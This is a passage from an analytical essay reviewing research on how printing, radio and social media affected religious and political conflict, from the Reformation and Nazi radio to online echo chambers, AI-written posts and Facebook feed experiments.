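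## Print, radio and political conflict

Kokotajlo supports his forecast partly by suggesting that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements. Historical studies support the narrower claims that printing helped Protestantism spread and that radio changed votes and sometimes encouraged violence. But these effects depended on who controlled the presses and stations and on what audiences already believed. Few of the studies looked at whether people stopped talking to their opponents.

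### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 printers were at work in 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities. After Martin Luther attacked abuses in the Catholic Church in 1517, printers spread his arguments quickly, and the 30 works he published between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies. This doesn't prove the press caused the Reformation, because cities with presses may also have been larger and more literate, and could have turned Protestant without them.

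*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) gets around this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg and his assistants ran the first workshops, and printing spread outwards from Mainz, so cities closer to it were more likely to have a press by 1500. If distance from Mainz had no other connection with religion, any tendency of nearby cities to turn Protestant would be due to the press. Under that assumption, having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. If 20 percent of cities without a press had converted, about 72 percent of similar cities with one would have. The effect fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 by 1600.

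The assumption about distance is open to question because cities near Mainz were mostly German-speaking, and Luther wrote much of his work in German. Rubin adjusts for other features of each city, but no adjustment can guarantee that distance mattered only through printing.

Historians have also doubted that printing could matter so much when perhaps only 30 percent of people could read, even in cities. Rubin's account suggests that the ideas in pamphlets could still reach people who never read them, because a small group of educated priests and scholars usually brought the Reformation to a city and preached to everyone else. He names other causes, including the Ottoman threat to central Europe, which led the pope and the emperor to make concessions to the reformers.

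Competition among printers also mattered. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) used the wording of more than 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe to estimate how Protestant or Catholic each city's religious printing was. One additional printing firm in a city just before 1517 was associated with about 20 percent more Protestant content. A city's only printer usually depended on official orders and so had reason not to annoy the council, while a rival without those orders had less to lose by doing so.

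Competition among printers might simply reflect a lively city that was open to new ideas. To address this, Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths in *New media and competition* (2019). A master printer's death could break up agreements between firms and let newcomers in, and its timing had little to do with residents' views of the pope. Competition still predicted what printers produced. In the 2015 study, competition mattered most in cities ruled by a feudal lord, where citizens had the least political freedom.

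These results come from German-speaking cities, and Pettegree and Hall warn in *The Reformation and the Book* against assuming that the German pattern held elsewhere. They also concern the spread of Protestantism rather than religious war. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, a century after Luther's protest, and the effect of early printing had already fallen by almost half by 1600. Bohemia had fought a religious war in the 1420s, before Gutenberg printed anything. Printing may well have made later wars more likely by creating more Protestant cities for Catholic rulers to fight, but neither Rubin nor Dittmar and Seabold test that.

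### How hills help to measure the effect of radio

Radio is easier to study than print, because a traveller can carry a pamphlet over a hill that would block a radio signal. Researchers use this to set up a natural experiment:

1. They find out where each transmitter stood and how powerful it was.
2. A computer model estimates the strength of the signal in every village, allowing for any hills in the way.
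3. They work out what signal each village would have received on flat ground and compare villages where this figure is the same. The remaining differences in reception come from the hills.
4. They test whether villages with better reception voted or behaved differently, and whether they had already done so before the broadcasts began.

Suppose two villages are both 40 kilometres from a transmitter, but a ridge shelters one of them. In the open village 30 percent of households listen to a party's broadcasts, compared with 10 percent in the sheltered one. The party wins 42 percent of the vote in the open village and 38 percent in the other:

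(42 − 38) / (30 − 10) = 0.2

Each extra percentage point of listening households adds 0.2 points to the party's vote share. If 25 percent of households listen nationally, radio adds about 5 points to the party's national result (25 × 0.2).

The comparison fails if the ridge also affects politics in another way, for example by cutting the sheltered village off from markets and newspapers. Researchers therefore adjust for altitude, wealth and distance from towns. The method also misses effects that reach both villages equally. If radio makes a politician famous and newspapers everywhere then write about him, the sheltered village changes too, and the difference between the villages understates radio's total effect.

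### German radio before and after January 1933

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) applied a version of this method to about 950 German districts. Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create large differences in reception, so they also relied on distance from transmitters. Using distance makes the comparison less reliable, because engineers put transmitters near big cities. The researchers adjusted for each district's population and its distance from the nearest city of at least 50,000 people.

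The study benefits from two sudden changes in what the stations broadcast. German radio avoided party politics until 1929, when the government began using it to oppose a nationalist referendum on war reparations. For the next three years, it carried pro-government news and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and took over the stations. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he spoke 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

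| Election | What the stations broadcast | Estimated effect of radio on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | No party politics | None detected |
| September 1930 | Pro-government news, no Nazis | 4.1 points lower |
| March 1933 | Nazi campaign, opponents excluded | 2.9 points higher |

In 1930, each additional percentage point in the share of households predicted to have a radio subscription lowered the Nazi vote share by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted subscription rate of 18.76 percent, so radio lowered the vote share by about 4.1 points (0.217 × 18.76). Without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote instead of 18.2.

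The reversal is good evidence that the broadcasts caused the difference. Even if districts near a transmitter had always been less friendly to the Nazis, that could not explain why they moved towards the party more than other districts did in 1933. The 1928 result also supports this, because reception made no difference when the stations ignored politics.

Radio's influence was still modest compared with that of other events in those years. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932, during an economic depression and while radio stations gave the party almost no airtime. Hitler was already chancellor when he first used radio, which makes it hard to believe the later claim by Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, that the Nazis could not have taken power without it. Radio accounted for about a quarter of the party's gain between the elections of November 1932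 and March 1933, and by then the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings.

Adena and colleagues also estimate that, if four voters listened to each subscribed radio, the government's message changed the votes of 37 percent of its listeners in 1930, while the Nazis' message changed the votes of only 10 percent in 1933. The government's propagandists were not necessarily better, because the Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also generally easier to turn people against a party than to win them over to one.

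### What listeners already believed

In the later 1930s, Nazi radio increasingly attacked Jews. Adena and colleagues measured the response partly by antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and by deportations before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by local people. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. They found no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, probably because the party organized that violence.

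The effect of Nazi radio differed greatly between cities. During the Black Death in the fourteenth century, people in many German cities blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. In cities where this happened, the effect was around three times the average. In cities where Jews had lived at the time but nobody had attacked them, the same increase in signal strength was associated with 28 percent *fewer* deportations and 45 percent fewer letters.

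Adena and colleagues conclude that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to think worse of the regime. If the broadcasts had only told people that they could attack Jews without being punished, they should not have reduced persecution anywhere. However, a massacre 600 years earlier is a very indirect measure of what people believed in 1937, and cities that had avoided one may also have differed in trade or government. The results are similar when they instead use the vote for a far-right party in 1924, with radio having more effect where that vote had been higher.

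Radio can also increase hostility when people overhear the other side. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues studied Croatian villages about a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. Many Croats near the border listened to Serbian public radio, mostly for its non-political programmes. Villages that could receive it voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti. Mill expected people to gain from hearing opposing views, but these listeners were overhearing a nationalist station aimed at a different audience and couldn't reply.

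### Who controls the medium

In Germany the government ran the radio stations, so a change of government reversed the political message of broadcasts within days. Adena and colleagues infer that keeping extremists off the air can protect a young democracy. The evidence from 1930 supports them, but extremists who come to power can use the same control against others. In the second half of 1932, the government put the regional stations under the interior ministry, and a few months later Hitler's government inherited that control and used it to silence everyone else.

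By contrast, no single authority controlled all the German printers of 1517, and competition among them helped dissenters most where rulers were least willing to listen. But open access does not always favor the same politics either. It helped Luther because he was the outsider, and it can equally help an outsider who wants to end democracy.

The American priest Charles Coughlin had tens of millions of radio listeners by the middle of the 1930s. When the CBS network stopped carrying his programme in 1931, he paid independent stations to broadcast it. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, then turned against him, and by the late 1930s he was praising fascism and attacking Jews. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), by the economist Tianyi Wang, estimates his influence using differences in reception caused by hills and transmitter positions. In counties with one standard deviation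 more exposure to Coughlin, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was roughly two percentage points lower. The effect was greater where more people were Catholic. Places with better reception were also more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German American Bund.

Coughlin did not come close to winning power. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, and Coughlin's broadcasts had to compete with many others. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association restricted the sale of airtime for controversial subjects, and most of the private stations that had carried him soon stopped.

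### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda led the murder of at least half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which had close ties to the ruling circle, called for the killing and sometimes named targets. Rwanda is very hilly, so some villages could receive the station while similar ones nearby could not.

In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with better and worse reception of RTLM, a radio station that encouraged the killing of Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for violence in each village, and attributes about 10 percent of it, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to RTLM. More of the militia violence he links to the station came from its effects on neighbouring villages than from its effects on villages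 that could hear it, perhaps because militias recruited and travelled across village boundaries. A simple comparison of villages with and without reception would miss the effects on neighbouring villages.

The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that writers on Rwanda gave radio far too much weight. RTLM did not reach much of the countryside, and its most violent broadcasts mostly came after much of the killing. Perpetrators he interviewed in prison more often described pressure from neighbours and local officials, who had recruited them face to face. Straus accepts that radio had some influence, for instance by reinforcing the message that the authorities wanted the killing.

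The two accounts agree more than they first appear to. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison depends on the station's patchy coverage, and his estimate attributes about 90 percent of participation to other causes. The accounts differ more on whether the station's remaining effect was marginal. A tenth of a genocide's victims is an enormous number of people, though the exact share depends on how accurately prosecutions years later reflect who took part.

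### Clubs and the Nazi party

Those recruits in Rwanda had plenty of contact with their neighbours, as did many early Nazis. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth counted clubs, including choirs and animal breeders' societies, in 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s. People joined the Nazi party faster in places with more clubs per resident. An increase of one standard deviation in clubs per resident was associated with at least 15 percent faster entry. Party members could recruit fellow club members who already knew and trusted them.

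This finding weakens the case that getting people to meet more often will protect democracy, but it doesn't show that talking with opponents helped the Nazis. German clubs often divided people by class and religion, and socialist workers had their own choirs and sports clubs, so many members probably met people much like themselves. Politics also mattered, because in German states with more stable governments, people in towns with more clubs did not join the party any faster than people in towns with fewer.

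### A spreading movement or a failing discussion

Most of these studies measure how far a movement spread, using votes, party membership or a city's religion, but a movement can grow even as people argue more. In January 1523, Zurich's council held a public debate on the teachings of the reformer Huldrych Zwingli, heard objections from the bishop's representatives and decided that he could go on preaching. This had much in common with deliberation by Gutmann and Thompson's standards, since people gave reasons in public and the council then made a binding decision. Four years later, Zurich drowned Felix Manz, a former follower of Zwingli, for his part in baptizing adults.

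In Germany, open discussion ended mainly because the government used force. By the summer of 1933, the Nazis had banned every other party and closed all independent newspapers. People had good reason to keep quiet whether or not they owned a radio. The figures on denunciations show neighbours turning on each other, which is a severe failure of cooperation. But no survey recorded whom Germans talked politics with in 1928 or 1938, so nobody can say whether the broadcasts had first driven opponents apart.

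Benjamin Olken came closer to measuring discussion in a 2009 study of Indonesian villages, where mountains block television and radio signals. Better reception led people to watch and listen more. They took part in fewer local organizations and said they trusted others less, as critics of mass media would expect. But Olken found no effect on discussions at village meetings or on how much money went missing from local road projects.

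## Observations of political discussion online

Olken could observe village meetings, but most studies of print and radio had to infer from votes how people treated their opponents. Online, people leave records of what they read and how they argue. On most measures, these records show political camps mixing more online than in families and neighbourhoods, though political news on Facebook is the main exception. Most comments are civil, but a small group of very active people writes much of what everyone else sees.

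### The isolation index

In 2001, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that internet users were starting to read only their own side. Critics now call such a closed circle an *echo chamber*. To test the warning, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, borrowed a measure from research on racial segregation. Their *isolation index* compares the audiences of the sites that conservatives and liberals visit:

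S = Σ (Cⱼ/C × Cⱼ/Vⱼ) − Σ (Lⱼ/L × Cⱼ/Vⱼ)

Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the numbers of visits to site j by conservatives and liberals, and C and L are the totals for all sites. Vⱼ is the sum of Cⱼ and Lⱼ, so it leaves out visits by people who call themselves middle of the road. Cⱼ/Vⱼ is the conservative share of a site's audience. The first sum averages this share over all visits by conservatives, and the second averages it over all visits by liberals.

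Suppose there are only two news sites:

| | Conservative visits | Liberal visits | Conservative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle News | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| River Post | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |

Conservatives make 80 percent of their visits to Eagle News and 20 percent to River Post, and liberals do the reverse:

Conservatives: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Liberals: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

S = 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, or 36 points

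The index would be 100 if nobody visited the other side's site, and zero if both sites had the same mix of visitors. Gentzkow and Shapiro found an index of only 7.5 for real American news sites in 2009. The two invented sites would produce about that figure if each drew 64% of its visitors from its own side and 36% from the other.

| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
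| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Workplaces | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| Families | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Online news was less segregated than many people expected because four big, fairly centrist sites received more than half of all visits. People who visited the extreme sites also read widely. For example, visitors to conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no increase in segregation between 2004 and 2008, although their data for those years were rougher.

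The table probably exaggerates the difference between websites and personal contacts. The figures for friends and family come from a survey that asked respondents how many people they were fairly sure were *strongly* liberal or conservative, which leaves out milder partisans. Visiting the same site is also different from having a conversation. As Gentzkow and Shapiro point out, a liberal and a conservative can read the same report and draw opposite conclusions.

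### Social platforms

*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News* (2016) used the browsing records of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online, from a time when most people went directly to news sites. People's news reading was more politically segregated when they reached articles through social media or search engines than when they went straight to a news site, but they also saw more from the other side. Both can be true because someone who reads only a centrist paper's front page sees little strong opinion of any kind, while a social media feed may show the same person many columns from their own side and a few from the other.

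The best evidence for echo chambers comes from Facebook. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues analysed the political news available to 208 million American users around the 2020 election. They found high ideological segregation, which increased from what users' contacts posted, to what users saw, to what they clicked on or shared. Some news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent on the same scale. However, political news is only a small part of what most people see on Facebook.

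*Social media and political polarization* (2020), an SNS research brief by Gentzkow, reports that people on Twitter (now X) mostly follow and engage with their own political side. But he concludes that echo chambers have been rare, because most Americans get their news from a mixture of sources. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) matched Twitter accounts to voter files covering 180 million Americans. Users' networks leaned towards their own party, but less than their neighbourhoods did. This agrees with the county-level comparison of online ties and physical contact described earlier.

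Whom people follow online may matter little for conversation, since only 2 percent of the discussion partners in Mutz's 2020 survey came from online sources.

### Three decades of rude comments

Even if people meet opponents online, they may only trade insults. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) covers about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest came from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. Google software estimated the probability that a reader would find each comment rude or disrespectful, and the researchers classed comments scoring above 0.6 as toxic.

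By this measure, 8 percent of comments in Usenet's politics group from 1992 to 2005 were toxic, compared with 7 percent of comments on Twitter news from 2020 to 2022. Most of the other collections were also below 10 percent. The figure was 19 percent for politics on Voat, a site with little moderation, and 1 percent for science on Reddit, so toxicity seems to depend more on the community than on the decade.

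A steady percentage can still mean many more insults, because people now write and read far more comments than they did on Usenet. The software may also miss politely worded contempt. People who only read leave no comments to study, so nobody can tell from these data how many stayed silent because of the insults.

Longer discussions contained a higher share of toxic comments, but the share did not usually rise as a discussion went on. The subjects that attract long discussions probably attract hostility from the start, since arguments don't seem to turn nasty simply by continuing. Avalle and colleagues also estimated the political views of some Facebook, Twitter and Gab users from the news outlets they liked, and found that longer discussions had a wider range of views as well as more toxicity.

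That finding complicates the worry about echo chambers, because it suggests that online discussions with the most disagreement also tend to be the rudest. If so, a platform that got more opponents talking to each other might also increase incivility. But the topic may explain the pattern, since a post about abortion is likely to attract both disagreement and insults.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual behaviour. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) followed users of Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, people tended to become less toxic the longer they used either site, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. The data don't show why this changed.

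### Hostile people with a large audience

*The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) reports little sign that going online changes how people behave, for example by making them ruder because they can't see the other person's face. Across eight studies with 8,434 participants, it found only limited evidence that online debate attracts hostile people or drives away calm ones. The hostile participants were mostly people who wanted status, and they were just as hostile offline. The paper also tested whether people misjudge how hostile online discussions are. Bor and Petersen suggest that these discussions feel worse than offline ones partly because more people can see what hostile individuals do.

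This conclusion relies heavily on what people report about themselves. Aarhus University's *The internet does not turn people into trolls* explains that the Americans and Danes in the research who tended to be hostile online said they were just as hostile face to face. *Algorithms and outrage* (Marie, 2024) reports that in a later survey of about 15,000 social media users, online and offline hostility had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. This means that largely the same people are hostile in both settings. Everyone could still be somewhat ruder online, because the correlation doesn't compare the overall level of hostility in the two settings.

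*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that survey of 30 countries, users met more hostility in less equal and less democratic countries. Many of these countries use the same few platforms, so platform design is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A small minority can dominate what others see simply by writing more. Suppose a town's online group has 1,000 members. Each week, 950 of them write one comment and the other 50 write 20 each. Only 2 percent of the occasional writers' comments are hostile, compared with 20 percent of the frequent writers' comments:

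| | Members | Comments | Hostile comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional writers | 950 | 950 | 19 |
| Frequent writers | 50 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,950 | 219 |

About 11 percent of the comments are hostile, and 5 percent of the members wrote 90 percent of those. If every member had written one comment, only about 3 percent would have been hostile. Ruth might conclude from this group that Republicans are angry, and Dale does nothing to change her mind because he has never posted anything.

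Participation on real platforms can be more uneven than this. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of the tweets. Blumer and Kleinberg found that the most active Reddit users are, as a group, the most toxic, though on Wikipedia the least active users are. Feed algorithms, which select the posts people see, could worsen the imbalance by favouring posts that provoke replies. Researchers have tested this by changing people's feeds.

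Avalle and colleagues found that at most about one user in a thousand was extremely toxic, but most active users had written at least one toxic comment. Banning the worst offenders would therefore still leave many toxic comments.

### Posts written by AI

AI lets one person produce far more text than the most active commenter could write without it. The most thorough recent measurement of AI writing in politics covers candidates rather than ordinary users. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examines material from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates in American elections between 2023 and 2025. Detection software identified AI writing in 8.2 percent of text samples from X, 7.5 percent from campaign websites and 3.7 percent from emails. In congressional and state legislative races, AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025. Challengers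 used AI more than incumbents did.

Campaigns almost never told voters that they used AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found one website that disclosed its use of AI, and no disclosure in a sample of 505 posts on X whose images looked AI-made. They may have undercounted AI content, because their image detector missed more AI images than it wrongly flagged real ones, and their text detector is less reliable on short posts.

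The most recent figures for ordinary users cover every subject, not just politics. Pangram, which makes the text detector that Gueorguieva and colleagues used, scanned about a million posts between April and June 2026. On X, AI had written 29 percent of posts over 250 words and 9 percent of shorter ones, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. The figures for Reddit were 13 and 3 percent. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* explains that the posts came from the feeds of Pangram users who agreed to share their results, so they are not a random sample.

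Political discussion may contain less AI writing than other subjects. *Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. The share of AI-written comments in the main politics community peaked at 1.28 percent in September 2023, while the share in a community for teenagers reached 8.46 percent. The paper suggests a possible reason, which is that people who come to argue want to express their own views. It counted only long comments that were almost certainly AI-written, so the real share was probably higher and may well have grown since.

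Whether an account is automated is a separate question from whether AI wrote its posts, since a bot can repost human slogans and a person can ask a chatbot to tidy up a sincere argument. During the 2026 race for governor of Georgia, up to one in four replies on X came from accounts that a private company classed as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). That share was a peak reached in periods such as debate week, and it depends on the company's own definition of inauthentic. Detectors are unlikely to catch all the coordinated AI accounts that some researchers warn about, because the makers of these accounts will try to make them look human.

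AI may change the tone of political debate as well as the amount. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that comments apparently written with AI help take more polarized positions but express milder feelings. That would mean people disagree more but are less uncivil. However, the study treats the most machine-like 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted, and some of those were probably written by people who write formally.

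### Twelve countries and two age groups

Affective polarization has fallen in some countries where people went online, although it should have grown there if the internet makes people dislike their opponents. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro) combined 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades. In the United States, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, the fastest growth of the twelve. The gap shrank in six of the countries.

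| Country | Change per decade, whole period | Change per decade since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

Norwegians and Swedes use the internet at least as much as Americans do. Polarization did not grow clearly faster in countries where online news spread faster. Internet use alone therefore doesn't seem enough to make a country's partisans more hostile.

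The figures since 2000 weaken this argument. Much of Sweden's decline came before most people were online, and since 2000 the trend has been upward in every country except Britain and Germany, although only the American rise and the German fall are clear enough to rule out chance. Germany is therefore the best counterexample, but the internet might still increase hostility under certain conditions, such as a two-party system or politicians who are already far apart. Polarization grew faster in countries where politicians moved further apart, but voters may have pushed them apart, and twelve countries are too few to separate the possible causes.

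*The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, found that polarization in the United States rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those under 40 in the two decades to 2016. Yet the older group used social media much less. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that people become hostile through their own time online.

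This evidence is weaker against an indirect effect. People who have never used Twitter may still see its most outrageous posts on cable news. Comparisons among users have a different problem, because people who already despise the other party may seek out the angriest forums. Researchers can solve this second problem by randomly choosing whose feeds to change, but participants in both groups may still see such posts on television.

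## Field experiments on social media feeds

Researchers have paid people to leave Facebook, offered them news from the other side and rearranged the posts they see. In the American experiments that measured affective polarization, the average change was less than three degrees on the feeling thermometer, and often too small to detect. Changing people's exposure to posts that expressed hostility towards opponents had the clearest effect. Social media could still have changed the country more than these results suggest, because each experiment altered the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone.

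### Leaving the platform

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,897 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who left watched more television alone, saw more of their family and friends, and reported being happier, but they knew less about the news. Their views on political issues became less polarized by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 standard deviations, or about two degrees, which could be due to chance.

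Two of the same economists then worked on a much larger version with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off it for one week. Affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations on both platforms, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

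The effect may have been small partly because people who quit Facebook still got almost as much political information. Participants normally got it about 26 times a week from all sources, and quitting reduced that by only about one time a week. Those who quit did take part in politics less, but mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions.

Leaving social media can also worsen people's attitudes toward other ethnic groups. In 2019, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues paid Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Among the 556 people in the sample, those who left Facebook thought worse of other ethnic groups afterward than those who stayed did. One possible reason is that many of those who left lived among their own group and met people from other groups mostly online.

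### Showing people the other side

In 2018, Chris Bail and colleagues published an experiment with 1,652 American Twitter users, all Democrats or Republicans. They paid some of them to spend a month following an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and media on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, by about 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations depending on how closely they had followed it. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance. Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, so this does not show whether participants came to dislike their opponents more.

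In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) found that opposing news made people a little less hostile. He recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018 and offered random groups of them subscriptions to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, or four conservative ones, such as Fox News. About half subscribed to at least one outlet without being paid to. Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller among those offered opposing outlets than among those offered outlets on their own side. For people who subscribed, Levy estimates a difference of 0.96 degrees.

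The participants' political opinions hardly changed, but they seem to have become slightly less hostile to the other party. This fits Mutz's suggestion that people can learn the reasons behind a view they still reject. Levy's and Bail's results may differ because a news report is probably easier to tolerate than a stream of messages from the other side's politicians. Levy's participants also chose whether to subscribe, while Bail's were paid to follow.

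Facebook's feed algorithm weakened Levy's treatment by showing people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both. Levy concludes that such filtering may increase polarization, but his estimates suggest that the increase over two months would be small.

Two other Twitter experiments that Lira Luttges and colleagues describe are less encouraging. In one, researchers replaced people's feeds with feeds that leaned the other way. People became more active on the site but did not feel they understood the other side any better. In the other, researchers recommended accounts with opposing views, and people became less willing to talk with an opponent. This is the only result here that directly concerns discussion between people with opposing views, and it suggests that reading opponents' posts is a poor substitute for meeting them.

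### Changing Facebook's feed in 2020

Meta also let academics change what people saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. Three experiments published in July 2023 each covered about 23,000 Facebook users for three months, and one also covered about 21,000 Instagram users.

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran two field experiments. In one, they gave people a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Some critics had proposed such a feed as a way to reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. In the other experiment, the researchers removed posts that friends had reshared. People then saw less political news and knew less about it. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from like-minded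 sources by about a third.

None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, puts all the effects below 0.03 standard deviations. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a related experiment, in which removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect either. Most of the presidential advertisements had been aimed at the parties' own supporters.

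Nyhan's result is the most relevant to the worry about echo chambers. Political news on Facebook was highly segregated in 2020, but Nyhan found that people who saw a third less content from their own side for three months did not feel noticeably warmer towards the other side.

In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that the experiment overlapped with temporary "break glass" measures, which Meta had introduced around the election to limit misinformation and incitement. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of the news people viewed on Facebook fell sharply after the measures began. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an emergency version of the algorithm, and the usual version might have done worse in that comparison.

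Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. They replied that they had warned in their paper against applying its results to other conditions, and that a fall over time doesn't prove the algorithm caused it, since the news and people's behaviour were changing too.

The experiment was a fair test of a chronological feed against the algorithm that Facebook was running, but that algorithm was unusual. The letter was about misinformation and doesn't show that the result for polarization would have been different in a normal month. Cunningham adds that Facebook had sharply reduced partisan content even before the experiments started, which would have left less for the experiments to remove.

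Meta paid for the research, and some of its employees were co-authors. According to Allcott and colleagues, the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. These terms protect against suppressed results, but Meta could still change the algorithm during the study.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Later researchers avoided this dependence by building browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to test the effects of hostile posts on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

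A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. The experiment lasted ten days. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

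- People who saw about 91 percent fewer hostile posts than their control group rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer.
- People who saw 23 percent more rated them 2.5 degrees colder.

Participants' feelings warmed when they saw fewer hostile posts and cooled when they saw more, as expected if the posts were the cause. Three-quarters of the 1,256 participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth could be anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while they saw fewer hostile posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

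Political posts attracted more likes and reshares than non-political ones, but hostile political posts did not attract more than other political posts. An algorithm that rewards likes and reshares may therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking or replacing posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' usual feeds, while the rest of the 9,386 participants used altered ones for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, the altered feeds narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. They also lowered an index that included questions about friendships with the other party's supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. Generalized trust rose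 by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but empathy for opponents and support for political violence did not detectably change.

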